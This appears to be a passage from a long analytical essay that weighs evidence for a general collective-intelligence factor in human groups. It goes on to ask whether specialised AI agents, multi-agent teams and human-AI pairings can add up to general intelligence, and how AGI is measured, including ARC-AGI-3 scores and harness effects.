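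Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed data on 487 groups from four earlier studies and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor. One of their objections was that some groups may not have been trying. Hunt reports that at least one group scored zero when asked to list uses for a brick, and Credé finds it hard to believe that a whole team couldn't think of one.

A few groups that barely try can create a correlation between unrelated tasks. Suppose 38 groups score about 50 on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 and no correlation. Two other groups barely try and score 20 on both. The correlation across all 40 groups will be about 0.3, even though the scores are unrelated among the 38 groups that tried. Something like this may have happened in 2010, when one of the 40 groups solved only 2 of the visual puzzles, three standard deviations below the average of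 11.

Woolley regards effort as one of the processes that make a group collectively intelligent, so she would not treat it as merely a source of error. That is reasonable for a real team, since a team that can't keep its members motivated will do badly at most things. It is less reasonable for strangers in a laboratory, because a bored group may not have adopted the experimenter's goal, like the woman who made a pattern on her IQ form. Its score is then weak evidence of its ability.

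Credé and Howardson also objected that a group can get consistent scores without working together. If members answer separately and the group combines their answers, the result may depend mostly on the individuals. In a study described by Rowe and colleagues, Kosinski and colleagues gave people an IQ test individually, then took the most common answer to each question among randomly chosen sets of participants. The average participant had an IQ of 122, while sets of twelve reached the equivalent of 145 without communicating.

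Woolley, Young Ji Kim and Malone answered Credé and Howardson in a 2018 working paper, which the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence lists in *Measuring Collective Intelligence*. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, *c*, which also predicted performance on further tasks. How members worked together was the best predictor of *c*, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition.

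With this many groups, the common factor is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Woolley and Malone were among the researchers, and pooling studies doesn't remove a problem that the studies share. If a few groups in each study weren't trying, the correlation they created would remain in the combined data.

Rowe and colleagues, who were not part of Woolley's team, reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the *c* factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least partly. The independent researchers often used different tasks and fewer groups, so the difference in results needn't mean that anyone did anything wrong, but it is a good reason for caution.

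Rowe and colleagues also compared how well different measures predict a group's performance. The table includes two results from earlier research that they cite.

| Measure | Evidence | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Eight samples from *c* research | 0.26 |
| Members' average IQ | Five samples from *c* research | 0.06 |
| Members' average IQ | Three earlier meta-analyses | 0.28 |
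| Quality of teamwork | An earlier meta-analysis of 138 studies | 0.27 |

In research on *c*, *c* predicts a group's performance much better than its members' average IQ does. However, Woolley's team produced all but one of the samples behind the 0.26. In the wider literature, members' average IQ and the quality of their teamwork each predict performance about as well as *c*. So if groups do have a common factor, it could reflect how clever the members are, how well they cooperate, or both, even if we call it "intelligence".

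The characteristics of high-*c* groups are also uncertain. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social sensitivity or the proportion of women. It divided the groups' ability into two factors, "fluid" and "crystal", instead of one. Groups with more conscientious (organised and hardworking) members tended to do better.

### How much depends on the task

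*The Task Space* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes 102 tasks from published research by 24 features, such as whether a task has a provably correct answer, whether people can divide it up, and how much creativity it needs. Each task then has a position in a 24-dimensional space, so researchers can calculate how similar any two tasks are.

To test the system, Hu and colleagues chose 20 tasks and made easy, medium and hard versions of each. They recruited 1,231 people, of whom 193 worked alone and the rest in groups of three or six. They compared each group with the same number of people working separately.

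Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but they beat the best individual on only five. Depending on the task and conditions, they ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. In Steiner's terms, even the successful groups often had large process losses. Groups thinking of ways to categorise foods produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, although three equally good people working separately could in principle produce three times as many.

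Hu and colleagues then used the results from 15 tasks to predict how groups would do on the other five. When they predicted how groups would compare with the best individual, using all 24 features gave a typical error of 0.28. Using McGrath's categories gave an error of 0.37, no better than ignoring the tasks. This is a problem for research on *c*, because Woolley and colleagues relied on those categories to make their set of tasks diverse.

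The most useful feature was whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer. McGrath classes both making words out of letters and writing advertisements as "generate" tasks, but groups beat the best individual only at making words. Everyone can see whether a word is valid, so members can work in parallel and add up their results, whereas a group writing an advertisement has to discuss whether it is any good. Groups also did relatively badly at moral reasoning, where the right answer is highly uncertain.

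Hu and colleagues predicted how much groups in general gain from working together on a task, not whether the *same* groups do well on different tasks, so these results do not refute the *c* factor. Suppose one team scores 90 on word puzzles and 50 on advertisements, while another scores 80 and 40. Both teams are much worse at advertisements, but the first team is ahead on both tasks. The researchers write on the project's University of Pennsylvania website that teams that excel at maths puzzles may not be good at writing short stories, but they base this on earlier research.

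A review of 21 studies by Graf-Drasch and colleagues (2022), including Barlow and Dennis, found that groups show collective intelligence (*c*) only on "well-structured" tasks. These tasks have a reliable procedure for reaching the solution, and either answers that people can check or a set of options to choose from. If the review is right, a group's general ability covers only part of the range that Malone's definition seems to require. Much of the work that companies give to teams, such as developing a strategy or designing a product, would fall outside that ability.

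The evidence mainly supports task-specific effectiveness, with a weak tendency for groups that do well at one task to do well at others. If the correlation between *c* and a further task is 0.26, a group in the top half for *c* has about a 58% chance of being in the top half on that task, compared with 50% by chance. Watching a team do a particular job is usually a better way to predict how well it will do that job than measuring its *c*. To make a convincing case for a general ability, independent researchers would need to test the same well-motivated groups on many different tasks, including badly structured ones, and show that *c* still predicts the groups' results after allowing for how well each member does alone.

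## Can specialised parts add up to a general whole?

In research on the *c* factor, each team member was a person who could already do a wide range of things. It is less clear whether parts that each do one narrow job could form a whole that does almost any job. Several writers on AI expect general intelligence to arise this way, but they disagree about what would integrate the parts.

### From Minsky's agents to patchwork AGI

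Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made the boldest version of the claim in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the book's prologue, he proposes building a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, and *Examining the Society of Mind* compares each one to a simple subroutine in a computer program.

One of Minsky's examples is Builder, which stacks toy blocks into a tower by switching on simpler agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. In *The World of Blocks*, he points out that Builder seems from the outside to know how to build towers, though it contains only a few switches. So a whole can have a skill that none of its parts has. But a machine that builds towers is still a specialist, and in Minsky's account a mind requires a great many such groups of agents, joined in the right ways.

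Malone thinks that general AI, whenever it arrives, will probably combine many specialised forms of reasoning inside one system. He points out that the brain is already a collective of billions of neurons. This shows that a general whole can have very limited parts. But a neuron isn't a specialist in the way a chess or translation program is, so the brain is only weak evidence that connecting such programs could produce general intelligence.

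In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", useful programs that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text. He pictures all possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. Broad services are large tiles, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet. Some services develop new services, so the system can fill gaps when it encounters them. In his slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler writes that "automated service development *is* general intelligence".

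Specialised parts may add up to a general whole without anyone designing it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI, by which they mean AI that can do any task humans can routinely do, may first appear in a network of more limited agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". Their main argument is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so companies will build and buy cheaper specialists. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, let these agents find and use one another's tools. The network's abilities could grow slowly as agents join it, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better program for assigning the work.

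### How the parts would work together

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no single agent in a group can produce. The work has four stages:

1. **Split the problem.** Agent A, the coordinator, divides the report into finding documents, extracting figures and analysing trends.
2. **Choose a specialist.** A gives the search to agent B, which can look up market news and company filings.
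3. **Pass the results on.** Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, takes figures such as revenue from the filings that B found. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse them.
4. **Check and combine.** A turns the results into a summary. The example has no separate check, but A could, for instance, compare C's revenue figure with the original filing.

Watson answered the *Jeopardy!* clue about Communist China by running many programs in parallel and settling the answer by a vote, so it didn't have to choose one specialist. This protects a system from choosing the wrong specialist, but the system also does work that it then discards.

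Malone calls Watson "a hint" of what a society of mind might look like. None of its programs was nearly good enough to compete at *Jeopardy!* alone, so the whole was more capable than its parts. But Watson couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Its engineers had chosen and connected all the programs to answer quiz questions, so combining them produced a much better specialist.

### The cost of coordination

Suppose that each specialist succeeds at its own job 95% of the time, and the coordinator chooses the right specialist 90% of the time. If the wrong specialist always fails, a step succeeds in

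0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

of cases. If a job needs four steps in a row and they are independent, the whole job succeeds in 0.855⁴, or about 53%, of cases.

A generalist that did every step itself would need a success rate of only 85.5% per step to match this team. So a team of specialists can do worse overall than a generalist, even if each specialist is clearly better than the generalist at its own job.

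| | One step | Four steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 85.5% | 53% |
| Specialists never fail at their own job | 90% | 66% |
| Coordinator always chooses correctly | 95% | 81% |
| Original team with a checker, fresh choice on each retry | 95.4% | 83% |
| Original team with a checker, same choice on each retry | 88.9% | 63% |

In this example, improving the coordinator helps more than improving the specialists, because the coordinator makes more of the mistakes. The checker in the last two rows detects 80% of failures, never rejects good work, and sends each detected failure back once. It helps a great deal if the coordinator then chooses again from scratch, but much less if the coordinator repeats its original choice, which seems more likely when the same program processes the same request twice.

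The example leaves out the information that can be lost when one agent passes work to another. If C reports a company's revenue without saying that the figure is in thousands of dollars, D can analyse it perfectly and still get the wrong answer. On the other hand, the wrong specialist won't always fail. If it succeeded half the time, all four steps would succeed in about 67% of cases instead of 53%.

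### Does the coordinator have to be general?

Builder coordinates other agents, but it has no general intelligence. In *Hierarchies*, Minsky explains that it doesn't decide which agent does which job, because someone has already arranged that. It carries out fixed steps until the job is done and can't deal with accidents. If the table is sloping and the tower keeps falling over, Builder can't decide to level the table first.

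This suggests that the whole can have general intelligence only if the coordinator does. Something has to understand a new goal well enough to divide it into parts, notice when the plan isn't working and make another. A system with a fixed plan relies on its designers to do this, just as Malone's collection of separate programs relies for its versatility on the person choosing among them.

Drexler makes the best case for the opposite answer. He argues that managing a job has only limited overlap with doing it. A company that runs a chemical plant needs chemists, engineers and accountants, but the person who coordinates them can know much less chemistry than the chemists.

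He also thinks fairly simple programs can match tasks to specialists. A system can describe every task and service as a list of numbers, called a *vector*, so that similar ones have similar vectors. If three numbers represent how much something involves language, images and law, a request to translate a contract might be (0.9, 0, 0.4). A common way to compare two vectors is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

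| Service | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Everyday translation | (1, 0, 0) | 0.91 |
| Legal translation | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.97 |

The system sends the contract to the legal translator without understanding law or French. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

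Something similar already happens inside some neural networks. Drexler describes a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts" out of thousands. The experts were small networks that all started with the same design. The designers did not assign them specialities, but in training they came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning.

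But choosing the nearest service is easier than working out which services a job needs. If a factory's output has fallen for no known reason, the manager can't tell from the request alone whether to send for an engineer or an accountant. And if no existing service suits the task, even the nearest match will be wrong. Drexler proposes calling on the services that develop new services. This is a reasonable design, but those services need to be general, so he has moved general intelligence to another part of the system without showing that we can do without it.

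Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI might not need a central coordinator, since agents could find one another directly and buy the skills they lack. Each agent would then have a smaller coordinating job, but would still have to recognise when a task was beyond it and judge which other agents could help.

A small experiment gives some evidence on how good a coordinator has to be. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, mixed strong and weak language models in teams that did research on the web. In all three model families they tested, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak coordinator also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. But with OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed teams with a coordinator did worse than all-strong teams.

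The weak coordinators included GPT-5 nano, which is still a general language model. The experiment therefore suggests that a coordinator can be less capable than the agents it directs, but it doesn't test whether a coordinator can be narrow. A coordinator probably needs breadth more than depth. A narrow program is enough when someone has listed the possible tasks in advance, but the coordinator needs to be more general as the tasks become less predictable.

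### People working with AI

Malone argues that people can supply the general intelligence while machines supply specialised abilities and knowledge that people don't have, so he doesn't think we have to wait for a general artificial coordinator. He later helped test how well combinations of people and machines perform.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to beat people working alone, but in many cases the AI would have done better without the person.

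According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI often fell short on decision-making tasks but showed much more potential in creative ones. Another MIT Sloan article reports that they were also more likely to succeed when the people were better than the AI to begin with.

A simple example shows why decisions are difficult to share. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and an AI system 90%, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, we would expect these results:

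- Both are right in 72.
- Only the AI is right in 18.
- Only the doctor is right in 8.
- Both are wrong in 2.

If the doctor always knew whom to believe, the pair would get 98 cases right. If she guesses in the 26 cases where exactly one of them is right, they will get 72 + 13 = 85, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to pick the right diagnosis in more than 18 of those 26. The doctor is the coordinator here, and she can waste the AI's ability by trusting it at the wrong times. Someone who is better than the AI at the task may also be better at spotting its mistakes, which would explain why combinations did better when people were the stronger partner.

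In creative work, people can usually combine parts of two answers instead of having to choose between them. A writer can keep one paragraph of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest, so the result can include work from both.

These findings are now mainly of historical interest. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the researchers searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments therefore probably used AI systems much weaker than today's. A better system could make the combination of person and AI more effective, or make it even harder for a person to improve on the AI alone.

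More recent work shows that sharing a task can still make it harder to complete. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, describe a 2025 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dealt with simulated customers. Its success rate was about 18 percentage points lower when it had to work with a customer than when it controlled all the tools itself. However, another language model played the customer, and simulated customers are often more cooperative than real people, so the test is better evidence of the difficulty of dividing a task than of human judgement.

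### Teams of AI agents

A team of AI agents often uses much more computing power than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. Kim and colleagues tried to do this when they compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. *Centralised* teams had a coordinator, *decentralised* teams debated, and *hybrid* teams had a coordinator and some debate.

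| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
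| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The best team for financial analysis had a coordinator, which could assign the news to one agent, the company's filings to another and the company's operations to a third, so that all three could work at the same time. A single agent had to look at everything in turn and often didn't search widely enough.

The planning tasks, set in the video game Minecraft, show how a team can create unnecessary work. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into position and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost the same complexity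 score (0.41 and 0.42), which suggests that teams benefit when the parts of a task are independent, however complex the task is.

Larger teams also use more of their budget communicating. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, while a hybrid team took 44. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that a team of ten would need about 157. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent very little for the task itself.

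They also propose a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination used only 20 tasks, and the statistical support for the rule weakened when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The averages in the table fit the rule only loosely. On office tasks, the single agent's success rate was well above 45%, but the best team still did a little better. On command-line tasks, the single agent's rate was well below 45%, yet the best team gained almost nothing.

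Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. They studied questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Their argument uses the *data processing inequality*, a theorem about passing information along a chain. If *A* is the answer, *C* is everything the first agent has read and *M* is the message it writes from *C*, then

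*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *C*)

Here *I* is the amount of information one thing carries about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from, and it may well contain less.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a single agent will find the answer. An agent that reads 500 pages may overlook the sentence that matters, while one of several agents reading 50 pages each might notice it. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of everything it is given, or when the team gets more computing power. In their experiments with three families of models, single agents did as well as or better than teams given the same amount of computation. They conclude that many of the reported advantages of teams come from extra computation and from how well the agents use their material.

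Yang and Shi tested Kim and colleagues' 45% rule in customer service, with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In about 7,950 conversations with six models, they compared a single agent with a team of three, in which a coordinator talked to the customer, a database agent made the changes, and an adviser interpreted company policy. In the main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In two cases where the rule predicted that the team would help, its success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on computation, the team at best matched the single agent, at more than five times the cost.

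The result probably exaggerates the disadvantage of teams, because this team had a serious design flaw. The coordinator had no description of the database agent's tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment on it. The flaw shows that a coordinator has to know what a specialist can do, even if it doesn't need to be able to do the specialist's job itself.

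Adding a specialist for one well-chosen job can work better than dividing all the work among specialists. Yang and Shi cite 2026 research in which a program checked an agent's actions against the conversation. This raised the share of the airline tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points.

All these team experiments are limited as evidence about specialised parts. The agents in Yang and Shi's team were copies of one general model with different instructions, and most of Kim and colleagues' teams were similar. A language model given the role of a database clerk can still answer questions about law, chemistry and French. If a team of such agents does no better than one of them, this shows that dividing the work has drawbacks, but not how much a group of truly narrow programs could achieve. When Kim and colleagues averaged the results for all six types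 of task, the best kind of team succeeded 47.7% of the time and the single agent 46.6%, so coordination did little to widen the range of a model that was already general.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that we could recognise patchwork AGI if a network regularly solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough different fields. A good experiment would therefore give a network of narrow programs a wide range of unfamiliar tasks and compare it with a single general model on the same budget. It should also record how often a person had to step in to divide up the work, because the general intelligence might come from that person rather than the network.

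## Are today's AI systems still specialised?

In 2018, Malone told Baskin that even the most advanced AI programs had only specialised intelligence, for tasks such as recognising faces, playing *Jeopardy!* or driving cars. He thought human-level AI was probably many decades away. His claim about specialisation was right at the time, but it no longer holds for large language models. A single model can now answer quiz questions, play tic-tac-toe, write software and translate a letter. By Malone's one-sentence definition, this is general intelligence to some degree.

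Many AI systems are still specialists, including chess engines and AlphaFold. How general the broadest systems have become depends on how we measure it.

### Counting tasks

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows show performance relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that translates Danish is compared only with people who know Danish. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

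| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None in 2023 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
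| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None in 2023 |

AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish reach the top level of performance but are classed as narrow, because neither can do anything outside its own field. ChatGPT performed at a much lower level but was much more general.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so excellent results on a minority of tasks don't raise it. Suppose one model scores at the 99th percentile on 45 of 100 tasks and at the 30th on the rest, while another scores at the 55th percentile on 60 tasks and at the 30th on the rest. Only the second is Competent, although many employers would prefer the first.

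In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most things, including maths and getting facts right. Models have become much better since then, especially at maths. Even so, in June 2026 *From AGI to ASI* described current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, its term for the Competent level. Today's language models clearly belong in the general category, but their level is less certain, because Morris and colleagues say that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

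Two columns may also be too few, because a model that can do only office work and research would share a column with one that can do nearly any mental task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality instead. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they reserve one of the higher levels for an agent that can work across most human cognitive domains.

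The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a much lower bar. It defines a general-purpose AI model, without reference to human performance, as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a simpler indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a billion parameters would therefore reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, so that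 model would have met both conditions.

The amount of computation measures what developers put into a model, not how many things it can do, and the guidelines allow for exceptions. One of their examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech. It passes both parts of the indicator but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A chess program trained with as much computation wouldn't pass, because it generates neither language nor pictures.

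### Comparing models with an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It starts from the psychological model that places *g* above about sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and turned the rest into ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points.

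Every domain divides into smaller abilities, each worth some number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people know or believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to unstated rules 1. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
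| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for storing memories come from tasks like recalling a shopping list the user mentioned earlier in the day, or remembering a person met yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for maths, including calculus, but none for these memory tasks.

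People grade the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to arrive at different scores. A score of 100% represents mastery of everything on the list, which many people with degrees wouldn't achieve, so GPT-5's total score of 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities.

Another objection, from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), is that a simple average allows exceptional performance in one domain to hide a complete absence of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would prevent this, but it would give GPT-5 a total of 0% because one of its scores is zero. If GPT-5 then gained a single point for storing memories, its total would jump to 49%, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 58%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, because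 a model with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

No later model seems to have a published score on the same basis. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and its successors are much stronger, so 57% is certainly out of date for the best AI. A new score would depend partly on what the grader accepts as memory. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long record of earlier work to read. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which one strength covers for a weakness, and argue that it won't work for jobs that take days or weeks. Other researchers accept such a record as part of the system. That choice changes the score by 37 percentage points on the best-known test of how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks.

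### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. The new test measures how efficiently a system learns, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach that goal. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. As in the earlier puzzles, the designers avoided words, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

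The score depends on how many moves the player makes:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and a model takes 20, it scores 25%. The testers stop the model after 50 moves, when its score would be only 4%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game has five times the weight of the first. An overall score of 62.7% could come from a model that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or from one that matched people on many levels and failed the rest.

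The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. A typical person might therefore fail some of the games. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but the selection rule doesn't guarantee scores close to that.

In six months, the best score on the foundation's ordinary set-up rose from almost nothing to well over half.

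| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that surrounds a model during a test. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a harness controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how it organises its planning, and that the benchmark doesn't fix these choices. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

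ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the 99.9% run, which used the Provider Adapter, because a model that efficient would score far above 62.7%.

More reasoning doesn't explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. Most of the difference probably comes from how well Astra keeps track of what it has already tried.

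News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models had different harnesses. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two settings similar to the Provider Adapter's. OpenAI's own title for the result, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a threefold increase, but going from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so those two figures may not come from the same games.

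According to The Decoder, Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rules out any harness that was built for it or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This seems right, since human players remember their earlier moves and a model that does the same has no unfair advantage. Malone's definition would also allow such settings, because the model and its harness together can count as the agent. The 99.9% is probably the better guide to what OpenAI's customers get, and the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

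Neither figure measures how far the skill extends beyond games of this type. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that developers had already weakened the two earlier versions of the benchmark, deliberately or not, by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzle's colours by name, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Its training data presumably included the code that matches each number to a colour.

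Something similar may have helped Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two rival models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra is newer still, so testing it on private games in an unfamiliar format would be useful.

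Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, calls the model "a meaningful step change" without such reservations in the statement OpenAI published at Astra's launch. He says it improved both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. The rise in scores on the Standard harness supports his claim for these games.

Smaller systems are still far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 in the benchmark's Kaggle competition, where programs run offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours. Its subtitle says that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reaches the opposite conclusion about the largest models. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, so it could evidently see the grid well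 enough. With the same harness, it still scored 0% on a different game. Perception may be a bigger obstacle for small systems than for large ones.

### Brilliant results and basic failures

The same model can be excellent at one thing and surprisingly bad at another.

| Model | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full marks for maths from Hendrycks and colleagues | No marks for storing new memories |
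| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, according to OpenAI | 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stated a puzzle's hidden rules before making its first move | Did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when the rules were combined in a less familiar way |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its conversation history preserved | 62.7% with only the notes it chose to keep |

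One explanation, given in *ARC-AGI-3*, is that reasoning models can automate work in a field if their training covered enough knowledge of it and answers can be checked exactly. Computers can check many mathematical proofs and run tests on code, so developers can give models endless practice at both. Few other jobs provide such clear feedback. The paper concludes that the models' reasoning is tied to what they know, whereas people can reason well about things they know little about. Astra's later results weaken this conclusion, but Opus 5's result on the less familiar puzzle still fits it.

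Some apparent failures have more to do with the test than with the model. OpenAI describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between turns. Other failures are real but temporary. By early September 2026, Astra had scored eight times Sol's 7.8% on the same harness, although Sol's score had looked like strong evidence of a basic weakness in July.

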